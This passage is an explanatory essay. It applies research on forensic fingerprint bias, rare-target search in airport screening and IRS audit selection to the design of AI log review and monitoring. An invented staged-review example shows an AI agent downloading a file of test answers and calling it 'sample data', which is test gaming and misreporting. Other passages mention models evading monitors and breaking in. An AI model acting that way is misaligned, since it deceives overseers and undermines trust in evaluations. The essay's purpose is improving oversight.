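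Under the FBI's rules, a single unexplained difference should have ruled out a match. One part of the print did not fit Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed it to a separate touch, possibly by another person. They also relied on tiny details such as pores, which the first examiner had not looked for until Mayfield's print was there to compare. The head of the unit found one pair of dots "very persuasive", although it was missing from most of Mayfield's recorded prints.

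Two other FBI examiners and an expert whom the court appointed for Mayfield agreed with the match, all knowing that the FBI had already identified him. The watchdog did not find enough evidence that this knowledge had caused the mistake, but a panel of outside experts thought it had tainted the later FBI examinations. The unit chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier in about three years and thousands of identifications, so either the examiners were extremely careful or the verifiers rarely objected.

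Searching a database made a coincidental match likely. Suppose that only one unrelated finger in 100 million resembles a blurred print as closely as Mayfield's did. If detectives have a single suspect, the chance that one of ten fingers matches by coincidence is one in ten million. A search of 470 million fingers should turn up four or five such matches. The same similarity is therefore much weaker evidence when the print was found by searching a database, and an examiner who is used to comparing suspects' prints will set the criterion for a match too low. One member of the outside panel had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years, and all but one involved computer searches. That proportion would be weaker evidence against computer searches if most fingerprint work had involved them.

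Suspicion of Mayfield as a person didn't produce the FBI laboratory's match, but it probably made the laboratory slower to give it up. The laboratory did not know that he was a Muslim when it declared the match, although Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, present the case partly as an effect of heightened suspicion of Muslims after terrorist attacks. By the time the Spanish police questioned the match in April, the laboratory knew his religion and knew that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The unit chief admitted that the laboratory might have been more skeptical of the match if the suspect had not had this background.

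### Examiners who contradicted themselves

Dror and colleagues tested five fingerprint experts, who had 17 years of experience on average. For each expert, they found a pair of prints that the expert had judged to be a match about five years earlier. A colleague of the expert then presented the pair as the prints that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, and asked the expert to ignore this background and judge only the prints. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know that this was the test. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stuck to the original judgment.

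Critics often point to the sample size. With four changed verdicts out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues answer that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and found no further changes, roughly one in ten would still have been susceptible. That answers the objection about size, but Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, point out that the study had no control group. Some experts might change their verdicts after five years even without a misleading story.

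As a partial control, two other experts judged all five pairs without any context and called every one a match. Pairs this clear would be unlikely to produce four changed verdicts out of five through ordinary inconsistency. But only two people made those ten judgments, and neither was rejudging an old case. National Academies slides describe a follow-up by Dror and Charlton that used more ordinary cues, though it was also small, with six examiners.

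The experiment also used only true matches, so it can't show whether the story made the experts worse at comparing prints or only made them demand more evidence. Curley and colleagues describe an experiment by Searston and others that included non-matching prints. People declared more matches when the crime was severe, but their overall accuracy didn't change. AI monitors showed the same pattern when researchers reworded the monitors' prompts.

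A larger body of research supports the general finding. *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, a 2019 review by Cooper and Meterko of the Innocence Project, covers 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines, including 11 studies on fingerprints. They conclude that analysts are susceptible to bias from information about the suspect or the crime, from the way they use comparison samples, and from knowledge of an earlier verdict. They also criticize the research for small samples, missing details about randomization, and some faulty statistics.

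Curley and colleagues add several cases in which context did little harm. Background information had no effect on judgments in one study of bullets and one of shoe prints. In a fingerprint study that varied the context, novices made 46 errors and experts made four. Some well-known results that do suggest an effect are also hard to interpret. In a real rape case, a laboratory that knew about an accomplice's testimony could not exclude a suspect from a DNA mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 examiners who were not told about the testimony, and 12 excluded the suspect while four called the result inconclusive. The testimony may have swayed the original laboratory, but laboratories often disagree about complex mixtures, and the study had no comparison group of examiners who were told about the testimony.

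### The order of a candidate list

A fingerprint database returns a ranked list of candidates, and the true match, if there is one, is usually at the top. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, changed the order without telling the examiners. They added thousands of lists to the normal work of 23 examiners, with the matching print near the top of some lists and near the bottom of others. When examiners picked a wrong print, it was more likely to come from the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. The computer's scores for the matching prints had no effect.

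This study is much stronger than the one with five experts because the examiners worked as usual, each of them saw many lists, and the researchers controlled the order and knew which print was correct. Still, paying more attention to the top of the list is sensible in ordinary work, because the match is usually there. The researchers deliberately removed this pattern. Even so, examiners may count the same similarity twice, first from the computer's ranking and again when they compare the prints themselves.

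Similarity scores can also affect how people compare faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, all of them innocent. They judged a candidate to be more similar to the perpetrator when told that the computer had given that candidate a high score, although the scores were random. In that part of the experiment, 74% of participants identified one of the three as the perpetrator. An AI monitor that sorts transcripts by suspicion similarly gives its human reviewers a score, along with a ranking.

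### Accuracy, independence and feedback

Radiologists benefit from clinical histories partly because these are usually true. The story about the Mayfield prints was false, and so were 12 of the 40 suggestions about mammograms. Experiments with false information measure how strongly people rely on what they are told, but they don't show whether relying on it is a mistake. Someone who sensibly follows a source that is nearly always right will look gullible when it is wrong. Curley and colleagues similarly argue that context pointing toward a match could make forensic examiners more accurate, since most real comparisons may be matches.

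Even accurate information can lead to a wrong conclusion when people count it twice. Suppose the evidence so far gives a suspect a 5% chance of being guilty. A confession then multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 and a fingerprint comparison multiplies them by 5, raising the probability to 51%. Now suppose the examiner knew about the confession and let it influence the fingerprint verdict, so the verdict already includes the weight of both. A jury that hears the verdict and the confession separately will multiply by 4 again and arrive at 81%. Knowing about the confession may make the examiner's verdict more accurate, but it makes the jury's conclusion less accurate. Curley and colleagues call this the criminalist paradox, a term they take from the legal scholar William Thompson.

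The doctor who orders a scan writes the request, and so can allow for what the radiologist knew. A jury is less able to do this with a fingerprint examiner's findings. Someone reading the final report of a log review often can't tell whether the reviewer had seen the alert, the monitor's score or a colleague's opinion.

The two fields also differ in how often people discover their mistakes. Biopsies show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and the Swedish researchers followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Radiologists and hospitals can therefore learn how far to trust a source. Fingerprint examiners seldom find out who left a print. The FBI learned of its mistake only because police in another country kept looking and found somebody else. Log reviewers are usually more like fingerprint examiners, since nobody is likely to reopen a transcript they have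 dismissed.

### Linear sequential unmasking

In the experiment with the Mayfield story, the experts had instructions to ignore the background and most of them still changed their verdicts. Dror argues that willpower and awareness don't remove bias, and recommends controlling when people receive information. Linear sequential unmasking does this in a fixed order, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes for fingerprints:

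1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and writes down its distinctive features.
2. The examiner then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The examiner may revise the first description only within set limits, and records every change.

An expanded version also covers other information about the case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should receive only information relevant to their task, and only after they have examined the raw evidence. They should then receive the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. For example, a forensic pathologist examines the body before hearing anything else about the death.

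In Mayfield's case, this procedure would have exposed the five features that the examiner revised and the five he added. At the time, the FBI did not require examiners to record their first analysis, and the watchdog could reconstruct part of it only because the examiner had encoded seven features for the database search. The prints would still have shared ten real similarities, so an examiner who followed the procedure might still have declared a match, though with less support. Blind verification, which the outside panel recommended, would have added a second judgment independent of the first. An evidence line-up, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene print with several people's prints without knowing which is the suspect's, would have done the same.

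The procedure is harder to apply when an expert must first decide what counts as evidence. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how crime scene investigators could work this way. Log reviewers have a similar problem, because they need some idea of where to look before they start reading a transcript of several million tokens.

### An AI transcript reviewed in stages

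In this invented example, an AI agent had to repair a program, and a monitor flagged action 212 as possible cheating. A coordinator who has seen the alert prepares the case for a reviewer who has not. The coordinator extracts actions 190 to 240 from the log and mixes them with four similar segments from unflagged runs. The reviewer knows that one of the five segments comes from a flagged run, but not which one. For each segment, the reviewer records what happened and estimates the probability of a rule violation before receiving the next piece of information.

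| Stage | What the reviewer receives | Estimate | Entry in the log for the flagged segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actions and their results | 60% | Action 212 downloads a file from an outside address. The file contains the expected answers to the tests that the agent runs at action 230. |
| 2 | The task and its rules | 95% | The agent may download software packages only. This file is not a package. |
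| 3 | The model's reasoning | 90% | The model calls the file "sample data". It may have misunderstood what the file was, but the description from stage 1 stands. |
| 4 | The monitor's alert | 90% | The monitor read the same actions and offers no new evidence. |

The reviewer may change the estimate at any stage but may change the description of an action only by citing a line in the transcript that shows the description was wrong. This rule is meant to prevent what happened with Mayfield's print. Without the rule, a reviewer who reads the model's explanation first might describe action 212 as downloading sample data and never compare the file with the answers. The reviewer can still consider the explanation at stage 3, because it is relevant to whether the model cheated deliberately.

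The alert at stage 4 would deserve more weight if the monitor had used information that the reviewer lacked, such as a firewall record showing that the same agent had contacted the address in earlier runs. The coordinator would then show the reviewer the record itself. The reviewer is never told the model's name or that another company has just reported a similar incident, because neither helps establish what happened at action 212.

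Staging takes more time because the reviewer reads five segments instead of one and stops to write at every stage. It suits flags that could lead to a serious decision better than the thousands that a large search produces. After the first reviewer has recorded a judgment, a second could search the full transcript for faults that don't show in the short segments. If a small team has already seen the alert, it can give the first stage to a new copy of an AI monitor that hasn't seen it.

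## Airport screeners and rare threats

Unlike the examiner in the Mayfield case, an airport screener usually has no reason to suspect a particular bag. Screeners look at each bag's X-ray image for three to five seconds on average, and hardly any bags contain a weapon or a bomb. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that rarity by itself makes people miss things, which is now called the prevalence effect. Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like baggage scans and missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

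Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern when people looked for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food. Ten people did the task in the ordinary way, and ten others could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next picture. The d′ and c columns in the table are calculated from the first group's average rates.

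| Pictures with a tool | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Missed by the group that could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

The first group could tell the pictures apart about equally well at every frequency, but required more evidence as tools became rarer. Some increase was sensible, but theirs was too large. At 2%, the best criterion would be about 1.0 if a miss were no worse than a false alarm, and lower if a miss were worse, as the instructions implied by telling them to treat a missed tool as dangerous. The false-alarm rates rest on fewer than 20 mistakes, so the nearly constant d′ is partly luck.

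In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same result in this much larger body of data. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as those of novices.

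People also give up sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) show that rarity affects both this criterion and a separate quitting threshold, which determines how long a person searches before answering no. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects per picture as targets become rarer. For a log reviewer, the equivalent would be closing a transcript after the first few hundred actions because the last 50 transcripts were fine.

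### How large the effect is

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing the "no" key and pressed it before they could stop themselves. When the second group could correct their answers, their misses at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%, and the researchers concluded that rarity makes no difference once people can correct themselves. But misses in that group still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. The increase was not statistically significant, but with only ten people, that is weak evidence that rarity had no effect. Later experiments have also not supported habitual key presses as a general explanation for the misses.

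Slips are unlikely in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers judged 1,400 pictures in about 80 minutes, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 a day. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses either, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Other studies did find the effect in trained radiologists. A log reviewer who has to write a sentence about each transcript is unlikely to clear one by accident, but could still stop reading too early or require too much evidence before flagging a transcript.

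Caruso and colleagues' analysis probably overestimates the average shift toward a stricter criterion. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, which suggests that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Also, more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked usable data. Still, the analysis predicts that nearly all new studies will find some shift in that direction.

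Most of these experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, but real threats are far rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, and found that detection falls with the logarithm of a target's frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The frequency of each kind of item mattered even though players were constantly finding other kinds. A reviewer who regularly finds models cheating on tests may therefore still be badly prepared for a model that breaks into a company. However, players may have missed some of the very rare items because they hardly knew what those items looked like.

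Working airport screeners show the effect too. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Wolfe and colleagues asked newly trained screeners to search five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs. Banned items were rare in every set but the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, where banned items were rare again.

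### The covert tests of 2015

Experiments like these use pictures, but a government can test a whole checkpoint by sending people through it with hidden test items. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security does this to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that the TSA had failed 67 of 70 such tests, according to officials briefed on the results.

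The official figures are secret. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress in November 2015 that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports tested. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were missing. ABC had reported tests at dozens of airports by "Red Teams" that set out to beat the system, whereas Roth said that the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training. If he is right, the results are harder to excuse by citing the testers' skill. The Independent quotes a TSA official as writing in 2013 that testers often make covert tests difficult on purpose, but that remark was about the agency's own testers, not Roth's auditors.

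Roth praised the department's quick response. The TSA changed its training, policy and leadership. Yet in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the DHS inspector general's office still described the problems found by covert testing as persistent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) observed 26 of the TSA's own covert tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) concluded that the TSA had improved its testing, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses it found had not fully worked. At a House hearing that year, a member quoted GAO's finding that covert tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that the TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. According to GAO, the department later added deadlines and made named people responsible for each weakness.

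### What a red team measures

The 96% miss rate (67 of 70 attempts) applies only to the items and testers in those attempts, not to all the banned items that pass through airports. Most banned items probably belong to travelers who forgot about them and didn't try to hide them, and screeners may find nearly all of those.

Routine records can't supply the overall rate either, because they contain only what screeners found. If a checkpoint finds ten weapons in a month, screeners may have missed one other weapon or 190. A month with no finds is just as ambiguous. Anthropic was in this position before July 2026, when its routine reviews had found no break-ins even though its stored logs already contained several.

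All 70 tests used a real test item, so they also can't be used to measure false alarms. Roth's auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole, so a failure could mean either that a screener overlooked something on a screen or that a machine never showed it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the ABC report for a miss rate of up to 95% among baggage screeners and presents it alongside laboratory results on rare targets. But nobody varied the frequency of threats in the covert tests, so the tests are not evidence for the prevalence effect.

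Log review needs two kinds of measurement. A red team can hide a skillfully disguised fault in the logs to find out whether a model trying to evade detection could get past every layer of review. Planting ordinary faults in the logs shows how many of them reviewers miss.

### Threat image projection

Many countries require airports to plant fake threats in screeners' normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real traveler's bag. If the screener flags it, they immediately see a message that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

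The projected images let the operator estimate screeners' hit rates, which real threats are too rare to allow. The estimate is rough for any one person, since a screener who finds 45 of 50 projected threats in a month could have a true hit rate anywhere from 78% to 97%. The hit rate also measures only how well screeners read X-ray images, so good results are compatible with the failures Roth described.

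Projection may improve detection too, because it makes threats seem more common. Suppose one bag in ten million contains a bomb and the software adds a fake one to the image of every 200th bag. The screener then encounters a real or fake threat in about one bag in 200, and so has reason to keep looking and to accept weaker evidence. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The performance data are not public, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is today.

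In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people detect rare targets in the laboratory, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only one raised detection. It interrupted the work with a short burst of pictures in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The burst also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly lowered people's criterion for reporting a target.

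Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with seeded cases scattered through the work. Their students searched for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary pictures contained one. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary pictures by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the cases has the advantage of letting supervisors follow a person's performance through the day.

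In a second experiment, the students looked for two letters, T and O. When all the seeded cases contained the same letter, the students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. Seeded cases made people look first at shapes that resembled the letter seeded most often, but people did not examine more shapes before giving up or get better at recognizing a target they had looked at. In this experiment, seeding directed attention, much as a briefing does when it names a fault. By the same logic, seeding a log review only with break-ins would make reviewers better at finding break-ins but do little to help them find sabotage.

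If projection works the way Wolfe's bursts did, it causes more false alarms at airports. The TSA screened more than 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015. If each had one bag, each percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate would mean 18,000 more bags to search by hand every day. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their task, telling a T from an L, was easy, and they acknowledge that harder searches would leave more room for false alarms. Their seeded cases also added a fifth to the workload and raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. No airport or AI company is likely to seed its records so heavily. An organization with that much spare effort could instead have a second person read the same records. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding was no better than a second reader in a simulated breast-screening task.

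### When people widen the definition

When targets become rare, people can also start to count more things as targets. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people colored dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from clearly purple to clearly blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change.

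This looks like the opposite of the prevalence effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference largely to feedback in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They had 51 people repeat the dot experiment, both with and without being told after each answer whether it was correct. When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. They found a similar pattern with rounded and bumpy shapes, although people who first did the task with feedback did not become more lenient afterwards.

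Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. People without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" more often than before, suspect they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. People with feedback learn which mistakes they make. When targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so these people become stricter.

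Results from searches of whole pictures partly fit this account. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found that people missed more targets at low prevalence when they had feedback. Without feedback, false alarms increased but misses did not change reliably. In several other tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, people became stricter only when they had feedback, and they did not become more lenient without it. Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners also became stricter with feedback and showed no shift without it.

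Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed rare tools three times as often as common ones even without feedback, but a message before each set of pictures had told them how common tools would be. So people probably miss more targets when they know that targets have become rare, and feedback is one way they can find out.

Somebody checks the transcripts that log reviewers flag but seldom the ones they dismiss, so almost all the mistakes reviewers learn about are false alarms. This should make them more reluctant to flag. Reviewers who never hear what happened to their flags might instead come to flag more readily, especially when the fault is as hard to define as recklessness. A company could then see a steady number of "reckless" transcripts each month even as its models improved. Having reviewers periodically regrade the same set of old transcripts would reveal a shift in either direction.

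### Monitors that judge each transcript separately

An AI monitor that starts afresh with every transcript can't be affected by earlier ones. It carries over no memory of a long run of "no" answers and no habit of giving them. Neither of these effects therefore occurs, as long as the prompt and the model stay the same. Seeded cases can still measure the monitor's hit rate, but they won't make it more alert.

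The monitor still has a criterion, which comes from its training and its prompt. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of faulty and sound transcripts, it may flag far too much in logs where faults are rare. A prompt that mentions how rare faults are could make it flag too little. Operators also adjust thresholds, and they get the same lopsided feedback as human reviewers. A team that raises the threshold each time staff complain about false alarms could reproduce the prevalence effect, even if the monitor has no memory.

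Some AI reviewers do judge new material after seeing earlier material. An agent that searches many transcripts in one session still has its earlier verdicts in context, and a monitor that reads a single long run may see a thousand harmless actions before a harmful one. People who check a monitor's flags also see one case after another. If only one flag in 200 is correct, the prevalence of real problems among the cases they check is 0.5%.

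An organization could test these effects with one set of transcripts, some seeded with faults and some sound. Fresh copies of the monitor would first judge each transcript separately, after being told that either one in two or one in 1,000 records is faulty. The organization would then place the same transcripts in long sessions where faults were either common or rare, with and without feedback on each verdict. Comparing results across prompts would show the effect of a stated base rate, and comparing them across sessions would show the effect of experience. Because the test transcripts are identical throughout, the organization could compare d′ and c directly and see whether rarity makes the monitor stricter, more lenient or worse at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones.

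## Tax audits chosen at random and on suspicion

Seeded cases show how many faults reviewers catch in the records they read, but not how many are in the records nobody reads. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same problem, because it audits only about 0.3% of individual tax returns. It picks nearly all of these because they look suspicious. It also audits a small random sample, mainly to measure how much tax people fail to report.

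### How the IRS picks returns

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program. It traditionally sorted returns into groups by features such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then drew some at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas most other audits take place by mail and cover only a few issues. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the random audits at about 2% of all audits for tax year 2014.

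The IRS selects returns for the other audits through several programs, whose details it keeps secret. One program scores returns with a model called the Discriminant Function (DIF). *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS fits this model to the results of the random audits. The underlying method weights the entries on a return to best separate returns that need a large correction from the rest. The IRS is more likely to audit new returns with high scores. It does not use the results of suspicion-led audits to fit the model, so earlier suspicions can't distort the scores.

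That protection depends on a random sample that has been shrinking. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), it fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. AI models now help choose the returns, and only 1,500 of the 4,000 came from a random draw covering all taxpayers. The IRS picked the other 2,500 because they were likely to need a large correction. In a simple random sample, cutting 14,200 returns to 1,500 would make the margin of error about three times as wide. Better grouping may offset some of this, but IRS officials expect their estimates to become less certain.

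### What each kind of audit finds

The IRS measures its selection methods partly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. According to the IRS's 2025 Data Book, the rate was about 13% for completed audits of individual returns for tax year 2021 (65,979 of 498,386), and 43% for people with incomes of $10 million or more. These figures combine random and suspicion-led audits, but there are too few random ones to affect the overall rate much.

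A low no-change rate can be misleading. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* points out that an audit also counts as a change when the IRS rejects a claim because the taxpayer never answered its letter. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the error. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reported in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that a new AI model for selecting returns would bring in more tax per hour of work but also lead to more no-change audits. An agency that looked only at the no-change rate would reject this model.

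Audits chosen on suspicion found roughly 14 times as much additional tax per return as random audits. For 2021, the IRS recommended about $7 billion in additional tax from its audits of individuals, or $14,000 per audit. From the random audits of 2014 to 2016, it calculated that examiners would have found about $145 billion a year if they had audited everybody, or just under $1,000 for each of about 148 million returns. The comparison is rough because the tax years differ and the IRS may not collect everything it recommends.

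Only the random sample could provide the $145 billion figure, because suspicion-led audits can't show how much tax is missing from returns that nobody suspected. But examiners also miss errors in the returns they check, and random sampling doesn't correct for that. The IRS therefore compares its examiners' results and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, which raises the $145 billion to $278 billion. The true figure could be higher if examiners all miss some errors, or lower if some examiners report errors that don't exist.

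### How a search confirms itself

Suppose a company keeps logs from two projects, A and B, and 10% of the transcripts in each are faulty. The reviewers are slightly more suspicious of A.

1. They read 60 transcripts from A and 40 from B.
2. They find six faults in A and four in B.
3. They conclude that 60% of the faults are in A and divide the next 100 reviews in the same way.
4. They again find six faults in A and four in B, which seems to confirm their suspicion.

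The reviewers could read logs for years without discovering that the projects are equally faulty. They count the faults they find in each project correctly, but each count depends partly on how much they read.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process mathematically for police patrols. Red and black balls in an urn represent the crime records of two neighborhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the neighborhood of that color, and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same color. When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, each neighborhood's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

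Small differences in the crime rate have a much larger effect on where patrols go. If the rate is 10% in one neighborhood and 11% in the other, the share of patrols sent to the second eventually approaches 100%. When the urn is evenly mixed, 11 of every 21 new balls come from the second neighborhood, so the police then draw its color slightly more often. At every later mixture, the second neighborhood's share of the new balls is still higher than its share of the balls already in the urn.

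This can take a very long time. If we ignore chance and start with one ball of each color, the first neighborhood would still get about 22% of patrols after police had recorded a million crimes in the second. It happens faster when the difference between the neighborhoods is larger. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, where one of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

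A patrol in the 11% neighborhood finds slightly more crime, so concentrating patrols there isn't necessarily a bad way to discover crimes. But the police stop learning about the other neighborhood and won't notice if crime there rises. Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the police patrol, though they weaken the feedback without eliminating it. Hugging Face's disclosure was a similar report for OpenAI because it didn't depend on which logs OpenAI's staff were reading.

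Ensign and colleagues give a discovery less weight the more often police search the area. If police spend 90% of their time in one neighborhood, the model discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the example with two projects, dividing the faults by the number of transcripts read makes the same correction, since 6/60 and 4/40 are both 10%. This only works if reviewers keep reading some transcripts from each project and judge both by the same standard. If they flag A's transcripts on weaker evidence because they suspect A, its fault rate will look higher even after the correction.

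Henderson and colleagues tested how much random selection is needed, using data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave substantially wrong estimates for the whole population. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the error, but the estimate could still be biased. The researchers therefore also designed a method that gives every return a known chance of selection. This method guarantees an unbiased estimate and brings in about as much money, but the estimate varies more from sample to sample.

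The IRS may be moving closer to such a feedback loop. TIGTA recommends using audit results to improve the newer AI selection models, for example by dropping issues that are consistently unproductive. Examiners can add issues the model did not suggest, which offers some protection, but only on returns already selected for audit. The IRS is also considering combining suspicion-led audits with its reduced random sample to estimate unpaid tax. Both ideas are reasonable if the IRS adjusts for how it chose each return.

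### A suspicion aimed at the wrong target

A selection rule can also go wrong without any feedback. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods. Much of the difference was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

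The researchers attribute the difference among these claimants largely to the IRS's focus on wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Some business owners hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. The tax on the hidden income can be far larger than the credit, but a model that selects returns only for wrongly claimed credits doesn't count it. The people with the most unpaid tax of this sort were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which is the kind of error the IRS was looking for.

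Suspicion-led audits could not have revealed this, because they don't show what an audit would have found on returns the IRS didn't select. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other selection rules. A rule that selected returns by total unpaid tax picked Black claimants less often than other claimants. It would also detect more unpaid tax with the same number of audits, but the average audit would cost more because more audits would have to examine business income.

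The IRS has since acknowledged the disparity. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, the agency began testing two new selection models and moved staff to other audits, but did not yet have results. Auditors can keep acting on old suspicions for years if nobody tests them. GAO found that the IRS had not updated some risk scores in one of its automated selection systems since 2001.

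Random audits also burden honest taxpayers, who have to document a correct return line by line. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a list of proposals to Congress from an independent office within the IRS, recommends compensating people whose random audits end without a change. For a company that reads its own test logs at random, the burden is mainly reviewers' time, though reading customers' conversations this way would raise privacy concerns.

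### Estimating what two reviews missed

Two independent reviews of the same records can show roughly how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture and recapture, to count animals. If the reviews find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

For example, suppose one review finds 30 faults and another finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second review caught 40% of the first review's faults. If it also caught 40% of all faults, the total is 50. Together the reviews found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38, so they missed about 12. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 60 with 10 shared faults or about 43 with 14. False alarms also distort it, so somebody has to confirm the faults first.

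When reviewers share a hypothesis, their estimate of the total number of faults is too low. Suppose the logs contain 100 faults, half of which are break-ins. Two reviewers look only for break-ins, and each finds 40 of the 50. If they work separately, about 32 break-ins will be found by both, which gives an estimate of 40 × 40/32 = 50. That is the right number of break-ins, but the reviewers have no sign that another 50 faults exist.

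Open reviews have a milder version of this problem because some faults are easier to spot than others. If two reviewers each catch 80% of 50 obvious faults and 20% of 50 subtle ones, each finds 50 faults, and about 34 of these are found by both. The total estimated from this overlap is about 74 faults instead of 100.

The IRS can't easily use this method because, according to its officials, it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot that came close, two groups of examiners independently looked for possible problems in the same returns, all from people with incomes above $30 million. GAO reports that specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues than the examiners who carry out the random audits did. The method's formula, which gives a very high total when the overlap is small, doesn't apply here because the groups had different expertise and nobody had confirmed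 the issues. The pilot still suggests that the usual examiners miss whole types of error.

### Dividing 2,000 reviews

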